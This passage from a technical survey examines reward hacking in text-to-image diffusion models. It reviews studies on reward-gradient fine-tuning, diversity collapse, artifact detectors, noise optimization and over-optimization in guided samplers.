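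These detectors have often failed against attackers who know about them. Stutz and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. The distance measure that Stutz and colleagues use can't serve as a detector, because it needs the original image as well as the attacked one. With a generator, the base model's image from the same prompt and noise could serve as the original, at least early in training while the two images still look alike. A detector of improbable images can't, by definition, catch on-manifold exploits.

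### What changes when the target is a reward model

The attacks on classifiers mostly stop at the first wrong label, so they find the nearest error. When distance is unlimited, the direction in which the score keeps rising matters more than the nearest error. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reversed the usual attack by changing images as much as possible while keeping the classifier's answer the same. The resulting images were spread widely through the input space, not just around the data. Salvatore and colleagues similarly found that the images a classifier accepts extend in nearly every direction. A generator that can move any distance from the data can therefore reach far more high-scoring images than the small-budget experiments suggest.

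A classifier's confidence can't exceed 100%, and as it approaches that limit the gradient of the attacker's objective shrinks. Reward models often have no such limit. Those that use CLIP's cosine score do have a maximum, but ordinary photographs score far below it. Training against a reward model therefore continues long after an attack on a classifier would have stopped.

The missing ceiling also affects where the exploits lie. Real pictures can only be so colourful or so symmetrical, so the score has a maximum along the manifold. If the generator reaches a smooth peak of this kind, the reward gradient has no component along the manifold, and any gradient that remains points straight off it. Stutz and colleagues made the same argument for a classifier whose loss is flat. A generator might therefore start with on-manifold exploits and move to off-manifold ones if training continues long enough,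 though a real run may end well before the peak.

The attacker's other advantage is a separate search for each image. The pixel attack takes up to 40 steps per image, and the noise-like pattern it finds is specific to that image. Such patterns mostly cancel out when a generator is trained, because the same weights serve every prompt. The latent attacks also search for a new code for each image and leave the decoder's weights unchanged, so they are more like steering a fixed generator than training one. Clark and colleagues' diffusion model is closer to generator training because it learned to fool a classifier through its weights.

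## Training runs in which image generators exploit a reward model

Clark and colleagues applied their method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used scores that ranged from models of human preference to a file-compression formula, and the images went wrong in several ways.

### What one training step changes

Training keeps the generator's original weights fixed. It adds the product of two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a layer's weight matrix $W_0$, so that the layer computes $W_0h+BAh$ from its input $h$, and it updates only $B$ and $A$. This technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), saves memory. Clark and colleagues did not train the decoder because doing so brought no improvement in early tests. Every image was therefore still one that the original decoder could produce.

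The generator still runs all 50 denoising steps for each picture. The gradient could go back through all of them too, but it can grow so large that training suffers, so DRaFT-K goes back through only the last $K$. With $K=1$, training treats the compressed code before the last step, $x_1$, as a constant, and only the network's estimate of the remaining noise, $\epsilon_\theta$, depends on the weights:

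$$x_0=\frac{x_1-\sigma_1\,\epsilon_\theta(x_1,c)}{\alpha_1},\qquad \nabla_\theta r=-\frac{\sigma_1}{\alpha_1}\Big(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}r .$$

Here $x_0$ is the finished code, and $\alpha_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the amounts of signal and noise in $x_1$. Over 10,000 steps of training on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), the generator's average score rose from 0.270 to 0.347 with $K=1$ and to 0.303 with $K=50$.

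The same weights act at every denoising step, so an update computed for the last step also changes the other 49. Clark and colleagues found that the trained matrices had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures much. Let $J_1$ be the Jacobian of the last step alone, $J$ the Jacobian of the whole chain, and $g$ the gradient of the score with respect to the code. The code then moves by

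$$\Delta x_0\approx\eta\,JJ_1^\top g=\eta\,J_1J_1^\top g+\eta\,(J-J_1)J_1^\top g .$$

To first order, the $J_1J_1^\top$ part can't lower the score, but the remainder can raise or lower it. So an ugly feature in a high-scoring picture may not be what raised the score.

### How the pictures changed

The run on the LAION aesthetic predictor used the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first, and then the generator converged on very similar high-scoring images. Training on HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less like photographs. Clark and colleagues describe their samples from the HPSv2 and PickScore runs as overfit to the reward model, with less variety and realism. A generator trained for longer on a weighted mix of all three reward models sometimes produced detailed pictures for prompts that asked for something simple. It also followed some prompts better.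 For example, it almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time.

Most of these changes exaggerate traits of ordinary pictures, as the on-manifold explanation predicts. The exaggeration was large. On the HPSv2 benchmark, eight generators not trained on that score averaged between 0.236 and 0.279, and the best DRaFT run averaged 0.354. Its gain over Stable Diffusion 1.4 was about twice the gap between the worst and best of the eight.

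Another run rewarded pictures that JPEG compresses badly. The generator filled its pictures with fine detail, and with further training it produced strong high-frequency texture and lost the subject. One octopus had more than eight arms. The reward is a formula that measures compressibility correctly, so the generator didn't fool an evaluator. But the run shows that LoRA training can take Stable Diffusion far from ordinary pictures when doing so raises the score. So the generator's own limits don't fully explain why training on preference models gave mostly vivid, recognisable pictures.

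### A mouse that a classifier calls a cat

Clark and colleagues used training as an adversarial attack on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They prompted the generator with "bear", "dog" or "mouse" and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to "cat". The generator learned to put cat-like textures on animals that mostly kept their original shapes. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies more on texture than on shape, as earlier research had found.

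This change is visible and has a meaning, unlike the faint pattern in the panda example. One reason may be that fur raises the "cat" score wherever it appears, so averaging over many pictures doesn't remove it.

The three meanings of "off the data" give different answers for these pictures:

- **The classifier's training data.** ImageNet has cats and mice, but presumably no mice with a cat's coat, so the pictures lie outside it. They are still close, because each patch resembles a patch of some training photograph.
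- **The base model's distribution.** The pictures are very improbable for the prompt "mouse", but would be ordinary for a prompt that asked for a mouse with a cat's fur.
- **Real pictures.** No camera has photographed such an animal, although an illustrator could easily draw one. People would probably see a strange mouse in a plausible picture.

The cat-textured mouse is an on-manifold exploit if the tolerance includes imaginary animals, and an off-manifold exploit if it includes only photographs of real ones. Either way, it differs greatly from the static that Salvatore and colleagues obtained by optimizing pixels against CLIP. However, the evidence consists of sample pictures, and a faint pattern beneath the visible fur may also contribute to the wrong label. Classifying the pictures again after shrinking them slightly, or using a second classifier, would help show whether it does.

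### Is the evaluator or the objective at fault?

Clark and colleagues attribute the loss of variety in their aesthetic run to flaws in existing evaluators, and regard finding such flaws as a step towards fixing them. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, where they prove that maximizing only the expected reward removes variety whatever the evaluator.

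The idea of the proof is that an average can't exceed the maximum. Fix a prompt, and let $r_{\max}$ be the highest score that any picture receives. For any distribution $p$ from which the generator might draw,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]=\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx\ \le\ r_{\max},$$

and the two sides are equal only if $p$ gives no probability to pictures that score below $r_{\max}$. A generator that can produce any distribution at all therefore does best by always making the top picture. Jena and colleagues reach this result with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. If several pictures tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal.

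The result fits the aesthetic run. The LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so the same picture scores highest for every animal. Clark and colleagues had also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the evaluator each time it scores a picture, but the generator collapsed even at a dropout rate of 95%. Jena and colleagues explain that averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward, $\tilde r(x)=\mathbb{E}_u[r_u(x)]$, so the same proof applies.

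The proof assumes a generator that can produce any distribution, which a real network can't. For real networks, Jena and colleagues rely on observation. After training on PickScore, for example, a larger version of Stable Diffusion produced pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn that varied little in pose or background. The proof also assumes that the score isn't flat at its maximum. If an evaluator gave the same top score to every good picture, a varied generator would score as well as a collapsed one.

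The proof would hold even for a perfect reward model, since a generator trained on the true human preference $r^*$ would also end up making one image per prompt, the best one. So the objective explains why the outputs converge, and the reward model's errors determine whether they converge on a good image. A loss of variety alone therefore doesn't point to a fault in the reward model, though Clark and colleagues are right that a bad final image does.

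Jena and colleagues count the loss of variety itself as reward hacking. It doesn't fit neatly into either the on-manifold or the off-manifold category, because both are defined for single images. Suppose a generator answers every request for a fox in the snow with the same attractive portrait. The portrait looks like ordinary data, and people may well prefer it to the base model's usual image, in which case it isn't an exploit under either definition. The fault is visible only when someone generates several images from the same prompt.

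KL divergence from the base model increases when a generator collapses, but it can't distinguish collapse from a shift toward glitches. If the base model makes a million pictures with equal probability, a generator that makes only one of them has the same KL divergence as a generator that makes only the glitches the base model produces once in a million samples.

Jena and colleagues propose a more specific measure. They use an image-recognition network to convert each picture to a list of features, compute the covariance of the features for each generator, and sum the squared differences between the eigenvalues, $\sum_i(\lambda_i-\lambda_i')^2$. The sum is near zero for a generator that moves all its pictures towards a new style without reducing their variety, but not for one that has collapsed.

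They also sampled with the base model for the early denoising steps and the trained generator for the late ones. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the resulting images to plain DRaFT's for both variety and quality. This suggests that much of the collapse happens in the early steps, before fine detail appears.

### Exploits that need no gradient

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of discrete codes. They used reinforcement learning, which passed no reward gradient to the generator, so we can't learn from their results where such gradients would push it. The results are still useful as a catalogue of what exploits look like.

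The rewards came from a version of Human Preference Score, the object detector Grounding DINO, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and the preference score and detector combined. Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it and often worsened others. Training on the preference score produced vibrant, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on the detector or the prompt judge produced simple, less varied scenes with a central object.

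Both reinforcement learning and reward-gradient training produce oversaturated pictures when the reward model is some version of Human Preference Score. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce pictures that the generator already makes sometimes, so the reward model must overrate strong colour among pictures the generator can make. This supports the on-manifold explanation for oversaturation, but it doesn't rule out an off-manifold component that only reward-gradient training would reach. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier conjecture that methods with direct access to the reward gradient are more prone to reward hacking.

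Every reward also left structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether evaluators detect them, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one with such a fault and one without, both for the same prompt. The preference score ranked the clean picture higher in 108 pairs and the LAION predictor did so in 84, so neither did much better than guessing. ImageReward ranked the clean picture higher in 133 pairs. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143.

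Hong and colleagues then made an artifact detector from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked it whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts and used the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as the score. They automatically tuned the question's wording on about 200 labelled pictures. The detector scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, although this could overstate its accuracy if the tuning pictures resembled the test pairs.

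They added the detector's score to each reward and trained again. GPT-4o rated the realism of the resulting pictures on a benchmark called WISE.

| Generator | Before training | Preference score | Preference score and artifact detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion weights | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.576 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion weights | 0.547 | 0.475 | 0.661 |

The detector improved realism in both cases but somewhat lowered aesthetic ratings. But training on the preference score alone reduced realism only in the larger generator's pictures, and made the smaller one's more realistic than before. The base models may already have drawn many of the duplicated limbs, and training with the evaluators may not have removed them. A fault that survives training is an exploit only if it, or something that comes with it, raised the score.

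### Two explanations from 2026

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, backpropagated rewards through the last two denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. They blame reward hacking partly on the usual loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=C-\sum_k w_k R^k(x),$$

where $R^k$ is the score from evaluator number $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. The constant $C$ stands for the highest score that a picture could reach. Since some prompts allow higher scores than others, they argue that a single $C$ pushes the pictures for some prompts past the best score that an acceptable picture can have.

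Prompts do differ in this way, but $C$ can't be the cause because it doesn't depend on the weights. Its gradient is zero, so training is the same for any value of $C$. The loss lacks a stopping point. A squared loss $(b-r)^2$ with a target $b$ for each prompt would provide one, because its gradient shrinks to zero as the score approaches $b$.

Ba and colleagues tested such a loss. About 28% of pictures from the model trained with it scored higher than the base model's on both of the evaluators they consider strongest, compared with 26% to 30% for ordinary weighted sums. Their full method reached 48%, but it has other components, including an automated check that drops evaluators when the pictures start to break down. By the end of training, it was using only the two evaluators in this comparison. In a separate test, human judges preferred the full method's pictures to the base model's 76%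 of the time.

Their definition of reward hacking also settles part of the question in advance, because a picture counts only if it scores higher than every acceptable picture for its prompt while looking worse than all of them. The gaudy but acceptable fox that an evaluator overrates would never count.

Ba and colleagues' list of how training on each evaluator changes pictures is more informative. Training on HPSv2 led to oversaturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes, and training on CLIP led to pixelated texture and lost detail. These are the clearest signs of off-manifold movement in any of the reward-gradient runs described here. However, the descriptions are a vision-language model's summaries of example pictures, and Ba and colleagues don't report whether filtering out the stripes would lower the score. The stripes could be a side effect of unstable training.

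Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Explore or Converge?*. Reinforcement learning for diffusion models commonly rewards every denoising step with the finished picture's score. Yan and colleagues argue that this repetition encourages shortcuts, which appear as repeated structures, exaggerated local patterns and collapse. They give the preference reward only to the middle steps. They reward the early steps for leaving the noise quickly and the late steps for staying close to the base model's output.

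They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 until its aesthetic score reached about 6.0, and compared it with a model trained by a standard method to a similar score. Their model's pictures were more varied and much closer to a reference set, with a Fréchet inception distance of 49 instead of 95. These results support the remedy for reinforcement learning, but they don't explain the collapse under DRaFT with $K=1$, which computes its gradient at a single denoising step and copies no score to the others. Copying the score across steps may make the collapse worse, but collapse also occurs without it.

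### Which data each artifact leaves

The table sorts the reported artifacts by which data they fall outside. The entries are judgements based on descriptions and sample images, since none of these studies measured distance from a manifold. The reward model here is one trained on human ratings of generated images, such as HPSv2 or PickScore.

| Artifact | Outside the evaluator's training data? | Improbable under the base model? | Unlike real pictures? | Type, if the score rose and the picture got no better |
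|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversaturation | Only when extreme | Increasingly | Only when extreme | On-manifold at first, off-manifold later |
| Stripes, pixelation, noise texture | Probably | Yes | Yes | Off-manifold |
| Duplicated limbs, merged objects | Probably not | Often not | Yes | Off-manifold |
| Garbled text | Probably not | Often not | Yes | Off-manifold |
| Repeated layout | No | Not one picture, but the set is | Not one picture, but the set is | Neither |
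| Ignored prompt | The picture no, its match with the prompt perhaps | For this prompt, yes | No | On-manifold |

Duplicated limbs and garbled text show why the columns need to be separate. No real hand has seven fingers, but older generators drew many such hands, and people compared those pictures to produce the training data for HPSv2 and PickScore. A reward model that overrates a seven-fingered hand may therefore be wrong about a kind of picture that was common in its training data. The usual explanation for off-manifold errors, that no training example constrained the score, doesn't fit this case. More careful ratings might correct the error.

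The table includes garbled text because it is a common fault of image generators, but none of these studies reports that reward training causes it. There is better evidence that reward training makes generators ignore parts of their prompts. Jena and colleagues found that generators trained on PickScore or HPSv2 consistently matched their prompts less well than the base model, as measured by CLIP. They also noticed that prompts asking for a photo often produced something closer to a cartoon.

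### Held-out judges with a common ancestor

After training a generator on one CLIP-based evaluator, researchers often check it with another, or with CLIP's own score for how well an image matches its prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 were both fine-tuned from the same network, OpenCLIP-H. If two evaluators inherit the same error, scoring images with one won't reveal that the generator exploited that error in the other.

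A small calculation shows the size of the problem. Near some picture, let the slope of the evaluator's error be $s+d_1$ and the slope of the judge's error be $s+d_2$, where $s$ is inherited and the other parts are their own. Assume that all three are perpendicular to one another. If the picture moves a short way along $s+d_1$, the judge's score also rises falsely, and the ratio of the judge's false gain to the evaluator's is

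$$\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2+\|d_1\|^2}.$$

If $s$ and $d_1$ are equally long, the judge scores half of the false gain as real improvement. None of these studies measured $s$ for real evaluators. $s$ is probably largest off the manifold, where fine-tuning on ratings changes the slopes least. Off-manifold exploits often fail on an unrelated network, but that is less reassuring when both networks started from the same weights.

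In one DRaFT run, a generator trained on PickScore averaged 0.288 on HPSv2, higher than any of the eight generators with no reward training. Although that score suggested the training had succeeded, Clark and colleagues describe their PickScore samples as overfit.

Scores from related scoring models do not always rise together. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone, its score rose by 7% in 400 steps while the HPSv2 score fell by 3%. When Hong and colleagues trained on the preference score, PickScore did not rise consistently. A fall in a related model's score is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rise is weak evidence that the pictures have improved. Unrelated models can miss faults too, as the object detector did when it gave equal scores to most of the clean and faulty pictures.

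## Experiments that steer a fixed generator at sampling time

A strange picture from a fine-tuned generator is hard to diagnose because training has changed the generator's weights. Steering keeps the weights fixed and uses the reward gradient only during sampling. One method searches for starting noise that leads to a high score. The other, guidance, pushes the partly generated picture towards a higher score at each step.

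When the weights are frozen, the base model could already generate any image that a noise search finds, so the remaining question is how likely it was to sample that noise. Guidance can be analyzed the same way if the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, because a guidance push then has the same effect as a shift in the noise. Experimenters can therefore study departure from the base model separately from changes to the generator.

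A generator with frozen weights can still produce samples off the data manifold, because it returns an output for every noise vector, including vectors that random sampling would never draw.

### Searching the noise for a high score

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, treat the whole sampling process as one function $M_\theta$ that turns noise $z$ into a picture. Starting from ordinary random noise, they solve

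$$\max_z\ r\big(M_\theta(z)\big)$$

by gradient ascent, separately for each picture. Their generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps, each of which adds new noise, and they optimized all of it. This gives the search about 50 × 16,384 = 819,200 free numbers, more than the 786,432 colour values in the finished picture.

The search reached scores close to those from training. Pictures from the base model averaged 5.37 on the LAION aesthetic predictor. About five minutes of search per picture raised the average to 8.59, compared with 8.94 for AlignProp, which trains the generator on reward gradients for about 12 hours. Generating random pictures for ten minutes and keeping the best gave only 6.53.

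These figures allow a rough estimate of how unusual the pictures are. At two seconds a picture, the base model can generate about 300 in ten minutes. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 300 lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, so one standard deviation is about 0.4 points. A score of 8.59 is then eight standard deviations above the average, which the base model would reach less than once in $10^{15}$ attempts. The real tail may be fatter, but very unusual noise is clearly enough to produce very high scores without new weights.

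Tang and colleagues also work out where the search stops. The gradient with respect to the noise is the reward gradient multiplied by the Jacobian of the picture with respect to the noise. It is zero at a peak of the reward, where the noise no longer affects the picture, and where the reward gradient is perpendicular to every change the noise can make to the picture.

In their example of a perpendicular gradient, the generator's data fill a horizontal line from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and the reward is height, $r(x,y)=y$. The gradient points straight up from the line everywhere, but changing the noise can't move a sample off the line, so the search gains nothing. Training that could add a constant to the generator's outputs would move them off the line at the first step.

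### Two types of reward hacking

Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In one, the optimized images exploit shortcuts in the reward function and score high but look almost the same as the base model's. In the other, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the images fall outside the support of the base model's distribution.

This division doesn't match the one between on-manifold and off-manifold exploits. A pixel pattern too faint to see would count as a shortcut because it hardly changes the picture, but it is off the data manifold. An ordinary fox picture that the evaluator overrates would also be a shortcut, and it is on the manifold. Tang and colleagues study only the out-of-distribution type, which they define relative to the base model.

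They demonstrate it with a small diffusion model trained on points spread evenly over a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre. The reward is

$$r(x)=-(x_1-1.4)^2-(x_2-1.4)^2,$$

whose peak is about 1.98 from the centre, well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. A generator that had learned the ring perfectly couldn't have done this. Its samples would have stopped near $(0.85,\,0.85)$, the point of the ring closest to the peak. They got out through the network's own errors. The reward here is a known formula, so the departure needed no mistake by an evaluator.

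### Improbable noise and a penalty on it

Tang and colleagues trace these errors to the noise. A diffusion model trains on Gaussian noise, and in high dimensions nearly all such noise shares certain properties. For example, a vector of 16,384 standard normal numbers almost always has a length close to 128. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random sampling practically never comes near it. Stable Diffusion was not trained on inputs that lack these properties. When Tang and colleagues gave it the all-zero vector, the image contained nothing recognisable, and a vector made by repeating one random quarter four times also gave a poor image.

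To detect improbable noise, they cut $z$ into $m$ blocks of $k$ numbers (they use $k=2$) and check the average of the blocks and their covariance. The average should be close to zero. If its length is $M_1$, the probability of a value at least that large is at most

$$p_1=2\,e^{-mM_1^2/2k},$$

capped at 1. A similar bound, $p_2$, covers the covariance. Because shuffling Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, they repeat both checks on 100 random shuffles and take the smallest value as their indicator, $P(z)$. A small drift is enough to trigger it. If every one of 16,384 numbers shifts by 0.07, then $M_1$ is about 0.1 and $p_1$ is about three in a billion.

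The regularized search adds these bounds to the reward, averaged over random shuffles $\Pi$:

$$\max_z\ r\big(M_\theta(z)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\log p_1(\Pi z)+\log p_2(\Pi z)\big].$$

They tested the penalty on rewards that contradict the prompt, rewarding brightness (the average pixel value) for prompts such as "black rabbit" and darkness for prompts such as "white chicken". With the penalty, the score rose slightly more slowly, but the pictures matched their prompts better throughout. Among example pictures of nearly equal brightness or darkness, those made without the penalty more often showed an animal of the wrong colour.

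The penalty made less difference with evaluators trained on human ratings, and Tang and colleagues cut its weight $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.1. Even without it, $P(z)$ fell much more slowly than under the brightness reward. They suggest that the aesthetic predictor gives low scores to broken pictures. If so, the breakdowns typical of this generator don't score well, even though static optimized pixel by pixel can. The penalty still helped, because optimizing the aesthetic score lowered HPSv2 and PickScore only when it was left out.

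The checks miss a different kind of improbable noise. Shifting all 16,384 numbers by 0.07 moves the vector a distance of 9, or nine standard deviations. If the search instead moves the noise the same distance along an irregular pattern that happens to raise the score, the change is equally unlikely to happen by chance, but the average stays near zero and the variance rises by only about 0.5%, too little to lower either bound. The penalty therefore excludes noise that the network handles badly but allows noise that is improbable only in the direction that raises the score. This may be why the regularized search still found pictures that the base model would almost never generate.

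### Is a white duck off the data?

The best-known example in the paper uses the prompt "black duck" and the brightness reward. After about 20 steps of search, the duck was blue and $P(z)$ was close to zero. After 50 steps, the duck was white. Tang and colleagues present this as out-of-distribution reward hacking.

But white ducks are common, and Stable Diffusion could presumably draw one from the prompt "white duck". The picture is improbable only for the prompt "black duck". Like the cat portrait generated for a fox prompt, it is an on-manifold exploit if people judge it worse for ignoring the prompt.

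The experiment's measurements can't show that the white duck picture is off the data manifold. Tang and colleagues gauge how far a picture is out of distribution by its CLIP score and by another model's rating of how well image and text match, and a real photograph of a white duck would do badly on both. A low $P(z)$ isn't decisive either, because it was near zero both for the white duck and for the unrecognisable image made from the all-zero vector. The brightness formula also worked, since the picture did get brighter, but it takes no account of the prompt.

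Other searches came closer to leaving the data. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding darkness with direct noise optimization produced almost completely black pictures in which the requested white cat had disappeared. Rewarding a small file size after JPEG compression made the pictures nearly blank. Both rewards were again formulas. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, a request for a fly produced a high-scoring picture without a fly, which is consistent with an evaluator that ignores the prompt.

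### Which directions raise the score

Tang and colleagues also compared two ways to steer when the evaluator returns a score but no gradient. One adds a little random noise to the generated image several times and estimates the reward gradient from the changes in score. The other adds noise to $z$, generates a new image each time and uses the differences between the images in place of the random noise, so the evaluator scores only the generator's outputs. Both then backpropagate the estimated gradient through the generator.

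On the aesthetic predictor, the method that perturbed finished pictures did poorly, and the one that perturbed $z$ raised the score much faster. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the predictor working only on real images. If so, its response to random departures from the manifold contains little useful information.

Another possible reason is that the poorer method used eight random perturbations per step, and eight random directions capture almost nothing of a gradient in a space with many thousands of dimensions, however good the evaluator is. The better method used only four, but the generator had already limited them to directions in which pictures vary. The experiment shows that a search can raise the aesthetic score by comparing only pictures that the generator makes, but it doesn't show that the evaluator's slopes off the manifold are harmless.

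### Penalizing drift in the pictures

Zhai and colleagues argue that no penalty on the noise is sufficient. They prove that the distance between two noise vectors doesn't bound the KL divergence between the resulting image distributions. The proof doesn't quite address Tang and colleagues' method, which penalizes atypical-looking noise regardless of where it started. The conclusion still applies, because typical-looking noise can produce a very atypical image.

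Their own method penalizes an estimate of how far the images have moved from those that the original noise $z_0$ would give:

$$-r(x_0,c)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\|s(x_t\mid z_0,c)\|^2-\sigma_t^2\,\|s(x_t\mid z,c)\|^2\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the base model's estimate of the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance at step $t$, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Zhai and colleagues derive this as an upper bound on the KL divergence, but leave how tight it is to future work. Their estimates of it are sometimes slightly negative, which a KL divergence can't be, and they attribute this to the small number of samples.

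They used CMMD, a distance between sets of images, to compare each method's pictures with 900 from the base model. The distance was 0.281 for direct noise optimization and 0.063 for their method. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred the pictures from their method in 80.30% of comparisons, although these had lower aesthetic scores. This is stronger evidence of reward hacking than most, because the held-out judges were people. On a larger generator, SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred the pictures from their method in only 55.75% of comparisons.

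We can't tell which kind of exploit a penalty on drift from the base model prevents. Zhai and colleagues describe the images from direct noise optimization as oversaturated and lacking detail, which could be ordinary traits taken too far. CMMD compares CLIP image features, so it would also measure drift in a set of well-painted but uniformly gaudy animals.

### Fifty pairs of ImageNet classes

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, a case study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured where steered images end up. Its generator comes from *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) and generates images of a chosen ImageNet class. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), which uses an ImageNet generator from the same work, explains that the text prompt affects the image only through the reward. An experimenter can therefore set the class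 to "panda" and have the reward model favor images that match "lion".

The case study covers 50 pairs of a class and a prompt, at varying distances in CLIP's text space. When the two were close, steering moved the picture from its assigned class to the one in the prompt. For the panda steered towards a lion, a classifier not used for steering gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. Leaving the base model's distribution for the assigned class was not a fault here, because the result was still an ordinary picture, only of another class.

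Beyond a certain distance, the pictures still scored 0.34 on HPSv2, the steering reward, which is close to the value for pairs whose class and prompt match, but two held-out classifiers gave the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14. The pictures scored −0.71 on ImageReward, against +0.30 for matched pairs. In the feature space of DINOv2, an image-recognition network, they were far from both the original class and the prompted one. Steering with PickScore produced the same pattern.

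This is the clearest sign in the steering experiments that an evaluator gave high scores to pictures away from the data, in the gap between two class manifolds. However, a picture far from both pandas and the prompted class could still be an ordinary picture of something else, or a hybrid that an illustrator might draw. The distances are also measured in DINOv2's features, where a faint pixel pattern may not show up.

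The case study warns that its four judges come from the same "CLIP-style pretraining ecosystem" and treats them as proxies for the truth. It also covers only one generative setup. But similar pretraining should make the judges share HPSv2's errors, so their disagreement with HPSv2 is more informative than agreement would have been.

The study also tried adding a classifier's output $\pi$ to the reward, as $r+\lambda\pi$. Increasing $\lambda$ smoothly improved class preservation and lowered the steering reward. The case study calls this a trade-off, not a fix, and suggests that some of the score depended on the images losing their class.

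### Over-optimization with an exact reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) show in *Are we really tilting?* that an approximation in most guided samplers makes them over-optimize even a reward with no errors.

Guidance is supposed to produce the tilted distribution, here $\rho(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$ up to a constant, where $\rho$ is the base model's distribution and $\lambda$ is the reward scale. The correct push at a half-finished picture $x$ is the gradient of $\log h_t(x)$, with

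$$h_t(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x\big].$$

The exact average over the possible finished pictures $X_1$ is impractical to compute, so samplers draw $k$ of them, often just one, and average over those instead. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this the plug-in estimate.

The plug-in push uses one ending per step, so each possible ending influences it in proportion to how likely that ending is. The correct push gives more weight to endings that already score well. When the reward has a single smooth peak, those endings are near the peak, where the slope is gentle, so the plug-in push is too strong.

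They solve the case of a Gaussian base distribution with mean $\mu$ and a reward $r(x)=-\|x-a\|^2$, which peaks at $a$. Let $v$ be the variance in some direction and write $u=\lambda v$. The correct tilted distribution moves the mean a fraction $2u/(1+2u)$ of the way from $\mu$ to $a$ and multiplies the variance by $1/(1+2u)$. With one ending per step, the sampler instead gives

$$\text{fraction moved}=\sqrt{\pi u}\;e^{-u}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt u),\qquad \text{variance factor}=e^{-2u},$$

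where $\mathrm{erfi}(s)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^s e^{q^2}dq$.

| Reward scale times variance, $u$ | Mean moved, correct | Mean moved, plug-in | Variance left, correct | Variance left, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 0.33 | 0.14 |

At $u=1$ the average sample overshoots the reward's peak, and the samples vary much less than they should. If the peak is two standard deviations from the base model's mean, the KL divergence from the base model is about 2.9 nats instead of 1.1. The error almost vanishes at small reward scales.

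Drawing more endings corrects the error very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distribution with $k$ endings differs from the one with a single ending by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. Their alternative, reward damping, costs no extra computation. For a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, replacing $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda\,\sigma^2_{1|t}},\qquad \sigma^2_{1|t}=\frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2\sigma^2}$$

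restores the correct push, where $t$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished picture). The quantity $\sigma^2_{1|t}$ measures how uncertain the ending still is. With $\lambda=\sigma^2=1$, the reward scale is a third of its full value at the start, half of it midway and 98% when $t=0.9$.

The plug-in estimate has another defect when the base distribution has separate clusters. In one example, two equal clusters lie on either side of zero, and the reward subtracts a constant $R$ from everything on the negative side. When $\lambda R$ is large, the correct tilted distribution puts nearly all its samples in the positive cluster. The plug-in sampler puts only half of them there for any finite $k$, because the reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Running the sampler $n$ times and keeping the best result gives the right cluster with probability $1-2^{-n}$.

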